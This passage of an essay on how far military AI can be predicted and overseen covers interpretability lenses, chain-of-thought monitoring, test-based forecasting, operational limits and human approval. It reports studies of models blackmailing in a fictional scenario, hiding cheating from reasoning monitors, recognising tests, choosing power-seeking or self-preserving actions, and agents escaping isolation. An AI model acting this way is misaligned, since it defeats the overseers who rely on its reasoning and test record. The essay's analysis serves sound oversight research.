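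Nanda suggests a duller explanation, that removing the patterns stopped the model from writing certain words, and that their absence affected what it did next. But he still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. If it had a 7% chance of attempting blackmail in each of those runs, the chance of seeing no attempts would be only about 2%, so his explanation probably doesn't account for the whole result.

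He also repeated some of the other experiments on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the general result convincing, though some of his examples were less clear-cut than Anthropic's. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and recommends using it more to suggest explanations than to confirm them. Nobody has yet published its false-alarm rate, which an army would need to know before letting the lens interrupt an operation.

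### Reading what a model writes as it reasons

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors on a model that cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught about 60%.

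The method depends on the model writing down what actually led to its action. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Similarly, a model that judged photographs could write about tracks and a gun barrel when it had actually relied on the mud. Dehaene and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them.

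Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they suppressed the J-lens patterns while Sonnet 4.5 solved mathematical word problems. Its performance suffered much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer at once, which suggests that it did some of its reasoning in the written steps. Planning to move a division across a river probably takes many written steps, from which a monitor could learn a good deal, but a quick judgement about whether an object is a tank may take none.

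Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who trains a model to produce reassuring reasoning may therefore lose the evidence monitors are meant to find.

### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains the evidence a monitor needs. A new model can be less monitorable than earlier ones. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths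 of output, so the decrease apparently isn't just a result of writing less.

Forkast, another news site, reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes its activity through the same layers several times before producing a word, which lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Forkast connects this to Astra's less readable reasoning, but that doesn't prove the technique caused the decline. It also reports that control over chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast presents this as an improvement, but it could make monitoring less reliable, because a model that can shape its written reasoning on request could also leave out anything incriminating.

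Several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had anticipated this danger in mid-2025, when they signed a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. The same article reports that OpenAI nevertheless said it would deploy its new model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. The company was therefore planning to rely more on a method that its own tests had found to be less informative than before. By the end of September, OpenAI (2026) had added a section to Astra's documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

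OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness. If army officers approve an AI adviser partly because they can monitor its reasoning, they need to test whether they still can when the supplier replaces the model, even if the new one gives better advice.

### Whether weapons need to explain themselves

Wood argues that explanations matter less for military AI than its critics suppose. Many autonomous weapons in service, such as missiles that home in on radar, use simple rules or no AI at all. He also thinks opacity is harmless in some advanced systems, such as software for dogfights between fighter jets, where he considers mistaken targets unlikely. That may be true once two pilots have found each other, but identifying aircraft from a distance is harder, as shown in 2003 when the Patriot missile system misidentified two friendly aircraft.

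Wood's main argument is about timing. If a drone has no link to an operator, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. Explanations given before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the drone might meet, which would make them too long to use. An operator who does have a link may have no time for a full explanation, and a short one may leave out the detail that misleads the system. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and spend less time training people with the system they will use. He would prefer handlers who know a system's behaviour well, as a dog handler knows a dog's.

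Lindelauf and Meerveld write that companies with the resources to build advanced systems either don't make them explainable or keep their methods secret to protect a competitive advantage, so the military can't tell what it is buying. They suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the market but let trusted government partners inspect it, and they want armed forces to employ enough experts of their own to use that access. They head a military data-science centre, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and they don't cite any test in which inspection reduced errors, but someone still has to be able to check a supplier's claims.

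The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since Wood doesn't object to explanations for engineers, and most of what Lindelauf and Meerveld want would happen during purchase and development. They disagree about how far good test results can replace knowledge of how a system works. Wood assumes that developers act in good faith, look hard for problems and test in a wide variety of conditions. If those conditions include tanks on roads and lorries on mud, the tests will reveal the drone's mistake without any inspection. But if every test photograph repeats the pattern in the training data, only someone who looks inside the network, or thinks to check whether the mud matters, will find it. The case for inspection is therefore strongest where armies can't test in conditions like those they will fight in.

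### Before fielding, during an engagement and afterwards

Interpretability is most useful before a weapon enters service, when engineers have months to search the network's features for suspicious clues, test the worst of them by intervening, and confirm the result with new photographs. They need the network's weights for this, so securing access to them in the supplier's contract is as important as the technique.

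During an engagement, an operator with twenty seconds might glance at a heat map but couldn't study a circuit. A probe takes almost no time to run, and the J-lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer, so either could act as an automatic alarm. But an alarm can't repair a bad rule. If the engineers made the drone hold fire whenever the total without mud would be 2 or less, it would spare the lorry on mud but also every tank, because the tank's shape contributes only 1. The drone would never fire, and the engineers would have to retrain the network. For a language-model adviser, an alarm could at least send a recommendation to a person for a second look, as long as false alarms were rare enough that people kept taking the alarms seriously.

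In an inquiry, investigators have time to study a decision. With the drone's last image and a copy of its network, they could repeat the calculation exactly, then run it without the mud to see whether the drone would still have fired. To do the same for an AI agent, they would need every message and document it had read, plus its random choices of words. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written largely by US defence officials, notes that a lack of explainability makes failures harder to diagnose. Nanda is especially keen to use the J-lens for such investigations, where a misleading clue wastes some time but doesn't cause a missile to be fired.

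### From the last decision to the next one

If the drone fires on the lorry and investigators establish that the mud raised the total above 2, they have explained the strike. To predict the next one, they also need to know that mud has the same effect in other pictures and that the next vehicle will be standing on mud.

The first of these can easily fail. Perhaps the network ignores mud whenever it also detects a road:

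total = 3 × mud × (1 − road) + 1 × tank shape

For the lorry in the field, where there is no road, this gives 3, as before, so the investigators' account of that strike is still correct. But if they use it to predict what the drone will do about a lorry on a muddy verge, they will expect a total of 3 and a missile, when the network's total is 0. They could not have learned from the record of the first strike that a road changes the total.

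The investigators can test whether their explanation is good enough by making forecasts from it. They would take a few hundred new photographs, use the explanation to predict what the network will do with each, and then run the network and calculate a Brier score. The test engineer who looks only at the position of the sun could make forecasts for the same photographs. If the investigators' score is no better than the engineer's, they may still have explained the strike on the lorry correctly, but a commander planning the next patrol should rely on the engineer's forecasts.

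## Predicting behaviour from tests and narrowing it with limits

The usual reply to the second premise of the argument against military AI is that people can forecast an opaque system's behaviour from its record, as the test engineer did from the position of the sun. Researchers have automated this approach and tested its accuracy, mostly on language models. The forecasts are good for familiar tasks and common failures, but get worse as tasks become less familiar and failures rarer.

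### Software that forecasts failures

An assessor is a model that predicts another system's failures. An assessor for the patrol drone might use the height of the sun, the distance to the object and the weather to estimate the chance that the network's next label will be correct. The drone could then hold fire whenever that chance was too low.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that an assessor for GPT-3 rejected hopeless tasks, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 69% among the tasks that remained. Nearly a third of those answers were still wrong. A stricter threshold would remove more failures but also more correct answers.

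GPT-3's own confidence predicted its results slightly better than the assessor did. For the largest version, forecasts based on that confidence had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.125 for the assessor. But GPT-3 had to attempt a task before anyone could read its confidence. The assessor needed only a description of the task and the model, so a commander could use an assessor before launch.

The same paper uses such forecasts to define a "validity envelope", the set of conditions in which a system succeeds often enough and people can forecast its success accurately enough. Suppose an army requires at least 95% correct labels and a Brier score of 0.01 or lower. The drone's network meets both requirements without glare, with 99.4% correct labels and a Brier score of 0.0055. With glare, it fails both because correct labels fall to 75% and the Brier score rises to 0.1875, so low sun is outside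 the envelope.

### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

An assessor can pick up clues that work for one set of tasks but not for another. To avoid this, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Ratings run from 0, for a task that makes no demand of that type, to "5 or above". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 published tests, and its ratings on a sample largely agreed with the consensus of five people.

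A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Typical questions from a set of school mathematics problems demand 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5% of the set correctly. On a set of hard olympiad problems, with typical demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it answered 13.3% correctly.

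The researchers then used these ratings to train an assessor for each of 15 language models. They scored each assessor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a question the model answered correctly a higher probability of success than one the model got wrong, when both are picked at random. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The staff officer who gives every label a 97% chance also scores 0.5, because the forecast is the same for successes and failures.

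In a preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compare this assessor with two others that work from the text of the question. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the task's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
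| Averages of numbers that represent each word | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned language model, but training with them took four seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics chip. The ratings were clearly better on entire benchmarks that the assessor had never seen. On those, the assessor that averaged the numbers representing each word did slightly worse than random guessing. An assessor that looks excellent in peacetime trials could therefore be useless in a war that poses different problems.

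Forecasts for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.71 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, the scores were 0.88 and 0.83. o1 was the more capable model, with 84% of all questions correct against GPT-4o's 71%, but it was harder to forecast on new benchmarks. The preprint attributes this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail. That would be a fault of the tests, not the model, but someone has to write harder questions for every new generation of models.

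The method also gives a rough explanation of a failure without inspecting the weights: the question demanded more logical reasoning than the model could do. So far it is of little use for the patrol drone, because the scales don't cover images, navigation or robotics. It is closer to what an army would need for a language-model adviser, but somebody would have to write scales for military planning.

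### Forecasting a model before anyone has trained it

A defence ministry that orders a system for delivery in two years may want to know how well a model that doesn't exist yet will perform. Scaling laws offer a partial answer. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, *C*:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

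Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, since it multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. OpenAI later accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

That error is an average over many kinds of text, and a particular skill can change differently as models grow. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of whether it had won. Larger models had been getting worse at this until GPT-4 suddenly did very well. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have forecast a further decline. A commander would want this skill in an adviser, and its sudden improvement did not show in the overall error.

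*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a more useful pattern in software and cybersecurity tasks, where an agent's chance of success falls steadily as the time a human expert would need increases. One explanation is that every step carries a similar risk of failure. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it completes a 69-step task about half the time and a 138-step task about a quarter of the time. A staff officer could use this pattern to decide how long a job to give an agent, but not to predict which step will go wrong.

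### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to test

A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time, because the software picks its words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate for each prompt the probability, *p*, that it produces a given behaviour. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* uses is:

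1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 prompts each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing unsafe behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, although a tester who examined any single prompt would probably call it safe.

The most dangerous prompts are usually missing from a small test, so the researchers extrapolate. They found that the highest probability among *n* prompts, p(n), tends to grow according to the rule:

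log p(n) = −A × n^(−β)

The constants *A* and *β* come from a fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the highest probability is 0.001 among 100 prompts and 0.01 among 1,000. Its base-10 logarithm has gone from −3 to −2, so it has shrunk in size by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches −1.33 at 10,000 and −0.89 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. A tester who had never seen a probability above 1% would then expect a much higher one in heavy use.

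Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average miss was a factor of about 50. A few very inaccurate forecasts must have raised that average, although most of the probabilities involved were tiny.

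They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 job descriptions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or move its data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no job description in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 0.14. Developers most need forecasts in those cases, because the test results contain no warning.

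Three studies from 2026 try to estimate rare failures with less testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, so that they occur often enough to count, and then corrects for the steering. The engineer could do the same for the drone by raising the share of trials with glare from 10% to 50%. In 1,000 trials she would expect 125 mistakes among the 500 with glare and about 3 among the 500 without. To correct for the extra glare, she would count each mistake with glare as 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and each one without glare as 0.90/0.50 = 1.8. The total is about 30, the same 3% as before, but she has five times as many mistakes with glare to learn from. The correction depends on her knowing how common glare will be.

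Searching for failures without such a correction gives different evidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A team that spends a week looking for a picture that fools the drone may find one that the drone would never encounter by chance. It may also find nothing because it searched in the wrong way.

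*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, without access to their internal workings. This would matter to an army if one question could tie up its planning computers during an attack. The paper also notes that OpenAI's method of simulating everyday use becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough.

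### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Testers often have only a run of successes to go on. Suppose the drone has examined 3,000 civilian vehicles in independent trials and fired on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% bound of about 3 divided by the number of trials comes from setting this at 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

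The drone may therefore still fail once in 1,000 vehicles. At that rate, it would fire on about ten of the next 10,000 civilian vehicles. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero. If it were 1 in 10,000, the drone would have a 74% chance of passing the trials and a 63% chance of at least one failure in those 10,000 encounters. If it passed the trials and later killed a civilian driver, that would not necessarily mean that anyone had cheated.

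Independence is a strong condition. If the 3,000 vehicles came from 30 flights over 100 vehicles each, and whatever causes the network's errors lasts for a whole flight, the testers have something closer to 30 trials than 3,000. They could then conclude only that fewer than about one flight in ten goes wrong.

The trials must also resemble use. Suppose all 3,000 took place in open country, but 5% of the vehicles in the war will be in towns. The trials are no evidence about towns, where in the worst case the drone might fire on everything. The bound for the whole war is then:

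0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

This bound is about fifty times weaker than the one from the trials. Nobody expects the drone to be that bad in towns, but that judgement is based on general knowledge about such networks, not on the 3,000 trials. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* acknowledges that testers may be unable to cover all the uses and conditions they can foresee, partly because collecting enough data isn't feasible.

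An enemy who adapts undermines the calculation more. As with the unusual netting, an enemy who discovers a rare weakness can trigger it often. More trials of the same sort would only have measured how rare the weakness was before the enemy found it. Jones and colleagues also leave such opponents out of their study.

After a software update, the old record no longer describes the network in use. Engineers can run the new version on the 3,000 recorded pictures overnight, and if it makes no mistakes, the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to it too, provided they didn't use those pictures to design the update. If they did, the test shows little more than that the network was fitted to those pictures. Recordings also can't show how the drone would have flown differently with the new software, so the army needs new flights to test that. If the supplier sends an update each month, keeping the bound at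 1 in 1,000 would take 36,000 trials a year.

### Models that recognise a test

A trial of a language model can mislead even if it closely copies the conditions of use, because the model may recognise that it is in a trial and behave differently. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a trial evaluation awareness. The drone's network does not have this problem, because it scores a picture the same way wherever the picture comes from.

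In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations. The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show how often they think about being tested.

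The same model can recognise tests unprompted at different rates in different settings. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts. In the fictional blackmail scenario that Gurnee and colleagues used, it did so in 71% of runs, probably because the story was more contrived. Both rates include only what the model wrote, so it may have recognised other tests without mentioning them.

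The blackmail experiment shows how this can make a forecast too low. By the usual calculation, 180 runs without blackmail put the true rate below about 1.7%, but the rate was 7% after the researchers suppressed the model's signs of recognising fiction. A cautious tester could have seen the danger without the suppression by counting only the roughly 52 runs that didn't mention a test, which would have given an upper bound of about 6%.

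Developers can make tests more realistic by taking the prompts from real use. Armies have few wars to take prompts from, and their exercises are easy to recognise because soldiers often mark exercise messages with the word "exercise" to prevent a real alarm. Even if a planning model behaved impeccably in ten years of exercises, its commander could still have little evidence of how it would respond to real messages.

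### Limits on place, time, targets and shots

A commander who can't predict each of the drone's decisions can still limit their effects. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". For a weapon, that scope can include limits on the area, time period, target types and number of attacks.

Suppose the patrol drone sees about 200 civilian vehicles in two hours over its ten-by-ten-kilometre area, and the network wrongly scores one in 200 above 0.9. The drone would make one such mistake per patrol on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. If the commander reduces the area to five by five kilometres and the time to thirty minutes, the drone sees roughly a sixteenth as many vehicles, about 12. These limits reduce the chance of a mistake to about 6% without making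 the network any more predictable.

By contrast, a cap on the number of attacks limits how bad the worst outcome can be but does little to prevent the first mistake. On the full patrol, there is an 8% chance that the network will misjudge three or more civilian vehicles. With two missiles, the drone can't fire on the third. With one missile, it can't fire on the second either, but the chance that it wrongly hits somebody is still as high as 63%.

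Limits on target type help most when they don't depend on the judgement in doubt. Telling the drone to attack only tanks helps little if its network mistakes a lorry full of pipes for a tank. An additional rule that the target must be transmitting like an air-defence radar would spare the lorry, because a separate radio receiver could check for the signal.

Some limits hold even if the network is wrong about everything. A drone can't stay in the air after its battery is empty, and a timer can disarm its missiles after thirty minutes. Engineers can write such a timer in a few lines of code and formally prove that it works. A boundary on the map is less reliable, because the drone has to know where it is, and an enemy may be jamming or faking its position signals.

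Even with all these limits, the commander can't say whether the drone will fire on the lorry. She can say that there will be at most two explosions, inside a particular square and before half past two. If scouts have just reported that the square contains no houses, she knows a good deal about the outcome but little about the individual actions. The half-hour limit also means the scouts' report is never very old.

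Limits can also restrict the drone to the conditions it was tested in. If the commander keeps it out of towns, the 3,000 trials in open country apply to everything it will meet, and the upper bound on its failure rate falls back from 5.1% to 0.1%.

### What the limits cost

A drone that searches a quarter of the area for a quarter of the time will also find roughly a sixteenth of the tanks. If the army flies sixteen of these short patrols to make up for this, the drones will again encounter 200 civilian vehicles in total and make one mistake on average. The army does gain sixteen chances for a commander to check fresh information and cancel a launch, but these help only if someone uses them.

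Choosing the area carefully prevents more mistakes for each target given up than simply making it smaller. Suppose 150 of the 200 civilian vehicles are in one market town, along with one of the area's eight tanks. Excluding the town cuts the chance of a mistake from 63% to 22% and gives up an eighth of the targets. But an enemy who notices that the drones avoid towns may move the other seven tanks there. Likewise, if the army grounds the drone when the sun is low, the enemy can drive at dawn. The drone would then miss far more targets because of the limits than the army expected from the trials.

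Strict limits also remove some of the reasons for buying an autonomous weapon. An army may want one because it can search a large area for mobile launchers whose positions are not known in advance, even after losing its radio link. A weapon confined to a small square for half an hour is better suited to a target that scouts have already located, and an ordinary guided missile might do that job.

### Agents and advisers

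A software agent has no battery or supply of missiles to limit what it can do. A thirty-minute time limit allows a drone only a short patrol, but it gives an agent enough time to issue thousands of commands. Limiting the number of commands doesn't help much, because one command might change a single file or every record in a database. A boundary on a map doesn't restrict an agent that works through a network.

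The nearest equivalent is a limit on permissions, such as letting an agent read intelligence reports but not alter them. This can work, but a capable agent may find a gap in the other software that enforces the limit. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Each permission the army withholds also makes an agent worse at its job.

An AI that advises a commander is harder still to limit in this way, since it only produces text and people act on it. One paragraph of advice could lead a commander to send a division across a river, and the effects would continue long after someone had switched the software off. The army could restrict the adviser to ranking targets that officers have already approved, or to choosing among plans the staff has written. That would greatly narrow the range of outcomes but also rule out the surprising plans that Simpson considers the main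 military value of such advice.

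## What operators can foresee, and the comparison with human soldiers

A commander who limits the patrol drone's area and flight time still has to decide when to launch it, and an operator with a radio link has to decide when to overrule it. Neither is likely to have an assessor or a Brier score available, so they rely on a mental model, which is a person's idea of how a system behaves and when it fails. Researchers have tested how good people's mental models are, but mostly with games and quiz questions rather than weapons.

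### Predicting an AI's next move

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a large programme on explainable AI. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), one of its reports, says the agency expected explanations to give users better mental models of the system, which would help them perform better and trust it to the right degree.

Researchers at Oregon State University, one of the programme's teams, tested whether explanations help people predict what an AI will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people with no training in AI watched a program play a simple war game. At 14 decision points, the program had to attack one of four parts of the map, and participants guessed which before seeing its choice. After each guess, one group got no explanation, a second saw heat maps of what had influenced the program,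 a third saw charts of the points it predicted for each option, and a fourth saw both.

At the end, the group that had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions of how the program worked than the group that had seen neither. But no group's predictions improved as the game went on. When the program made a choice that people found counter-intuitive, such as attacking a fort while an enemy tank threatened its allies, no group did better than the 25% expected from random guessing. In three rounds, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Some of the people with both had tried to consider everything on the screen. In one of these rounds, people without explanations simply guessed, correctly, that the program would attack the weakest enemy.

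People could predict the easy moves, but operators seldom need help with those. In four rounds, at least 75% of the group that received no explanations guessed correctly.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a better result from the same programme. Participants defended a base in a small scenario in the video game StarCraft II, using two squads of five marines against waves of three attackers. They could hand one squad to an AI, which the researchers had rigged to fail in about a third of the waves by walking towards the enemy without shooting. For example, it might fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After studying explanations of the AI's past actions, participants got better at choosing when to use it. Some even lured enemies out of the quarter where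 it failed. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations.

These participants had learned to foresee failures, but in favourable conditions. An experimenter led them through the explanations, which they read aloud. The researchers had also planted the failures, so the failures followed rules short enough to state in a sentence. A trained network's own failures may follow no such rule. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people tried to predict when a model would fail. Although the task had only three dimensions, their predictions got worse as the data and the model became more complicated.

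Druce and colleagues also found that people can form a false mental model of an agent by watching it perform well. They trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent would head towards an enemy and turn away at the last moment, apparently to dodge it. When the researchers removed the enemies or moved the agent to another part of the board, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. Anyone who had watched only normal games would have expected it to find the game easier without enemies.

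DARPA's studies eventually involved 12,700 people, most of whom worked unsupervised. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by the agency's Turek, reports that users preferred systems with explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. In one study, radiologists saw examples of how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. Predicting the answer is not enough for an operator, because to catch the drone's mistake about the lorry she has to know both what the network will call it and what it really is.

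### From one right answer to the next

People usually try a system a few times and generalise; few study it as closely as Druce and colleagues' participants did. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns regular enough for software to predict.

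A model's abilities need not follow the same patterns. In the paper's example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries both models may conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and that the second can do any mathematics. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type, and the user gives each model the questions it seems able to answer:

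first model: 100 correct out of 100 = 100%

second model: 200 correct out of 300 ≈ 67%

The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but it gives the user 100 wrong answers, while the first gives none.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with real models. Larger models served people better when the stakes were low but worse when they were high, because short interactions made people overconfident about the largest models. Those models, which included GPT-4, are now obsolete, and the participants judged from single answers instead of long experience. But the problem doesn't depend on the model being weak. An officer who sees an AI adviser plan a difficult road march well may assume that it can also plan a river crossing, and the better the first plan is, the more natural that assumption becomes.

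### Trust without foresight

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their minds. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which means deferring to a machine too readily, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants came from the general public, not air-defence crews, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more prone to automation bias than no course would.

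People can also follow a machine when it is plainly wrong. The opinion piece *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which users followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. They also reported more confidence in their answers, even after the AI had misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty AI. Starting from a rate of 75%, tripling the odds would mean that users followed wrong answers 90% of the time and resisted them 10% of the time, down from 25%.

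Explaining an AI's decisions can increase users' trust without improving their judgment. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that explanations of individual decisions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the AI's confidence, and that greater trust did not lead to more accurate final decisions. User studies often give inconsistent results, according to the survey, perhaps partly because the tasks differ so much. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that researchers often don't test explanation methods on people.

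*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes earlier research showing that the order in which people see a system's errors can matter more than explanations. An operator whose first ten flights with the patrol drone are under cloud may therefore trust it differently from one who meets glare on the first morning, even if both have seen the same number of mistakes by the end of the month. Trainers could show every new operator the known failures early.

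### Whether human approval is an illusion

In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, an essay in MIT Technology Review, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) makes the more radical argument that human approval of an AI's actions is an illusion. He argues that the person who approves an action can't know what the system intends, because nobody really understands the inner workings of these systems.

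On the first day, the planning program that learned to maximise ground held at hour 72 might recommend the same advance as a program designed to win the whole campaign. The officer who approves the advance can check the roads and bridges, but she cannot tell from the plan which goal produced it.

But people can sensibly approve or reject something without knowing the intention behind it, if they know its record or can check it another way. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who want a human in the loop presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, lists three reasons Petrov gave besides the small number of missiles: the warning system was too new for him to trust, the message had passed its verification checks suspiciously quickly,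 and ground radars had detected nothing. He could weigh these reasons without understanding the satellite software, because he knew the system had no long record and he had a second source of information.

Petrov's example also shows that, for this reply to hold, the system's record must cover the case at hand whenever the approver has no second source or no time to consult one. The approver then has only that record to go on. Maoz's argument has little force against the drone's network, which scores pictures and has no plan to conceal, but it is stronger against a language-model adviser, which may have a good record because it recognised when it was in an exercise.

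Approval can also fail when nobody doubts the system's intentions. Gupta cites press reports about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed 168 people. American investigators believed US forces were responsible, and a preliminary Pentagon review suggested an intelligence error about the location. The site had probably been on US target lists for years, and it isn't clear whether Maven proposed it. The people who approved the strike evidently didn't catch the error, and knowing the software's aims perfectly would not have helped them correct an old list.

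Workload makes such errors harder to catch. An official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes, day and night, although many people shared the work. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. An army that did so would save its officers' attention for doubtful cases instead of spreading it evenly over all of them.

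An army could measure how well human approval catches errors by planting false recommendations in exercises and counting how many its officers reject. If 3% of a system's recommendations were wrong, and officers approved three-quarters of those, as users did in the Wharton research, approval would reduce the errors acted on from 30 to about 23 per 1,000 recommendations. Approval would therefore be more than an illusion, but it would stop too few errors to count as control. Officers might catch far more with better training, more time and an independent source of information, and the same exercise would show whether they did.

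### Soldiers as black boxes

Commanders have always relied on people whose minds they can't inspect. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. When people justify a decision, we accept an account of what they believed and wanted, without asking for a description of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the same type of explanation, which corresponds to Dennett's intentional stance, and that it is a double standard to demand an account of a machine's inner architecture.

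Kovite, a lawyer and US Army reserve officer, makes a similar case about soldiers and describes experiments in which people misreported their own reasons. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean" with "moon" were about twice as likely as others to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. None of them mentioned the words when they explained their choice, and some said they liked the box. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, then justified their choice while looking at the picture. Sometimes the experimenter had secretly swapped the pictures. People noticed only 25% of the swaps and otherwise readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected.

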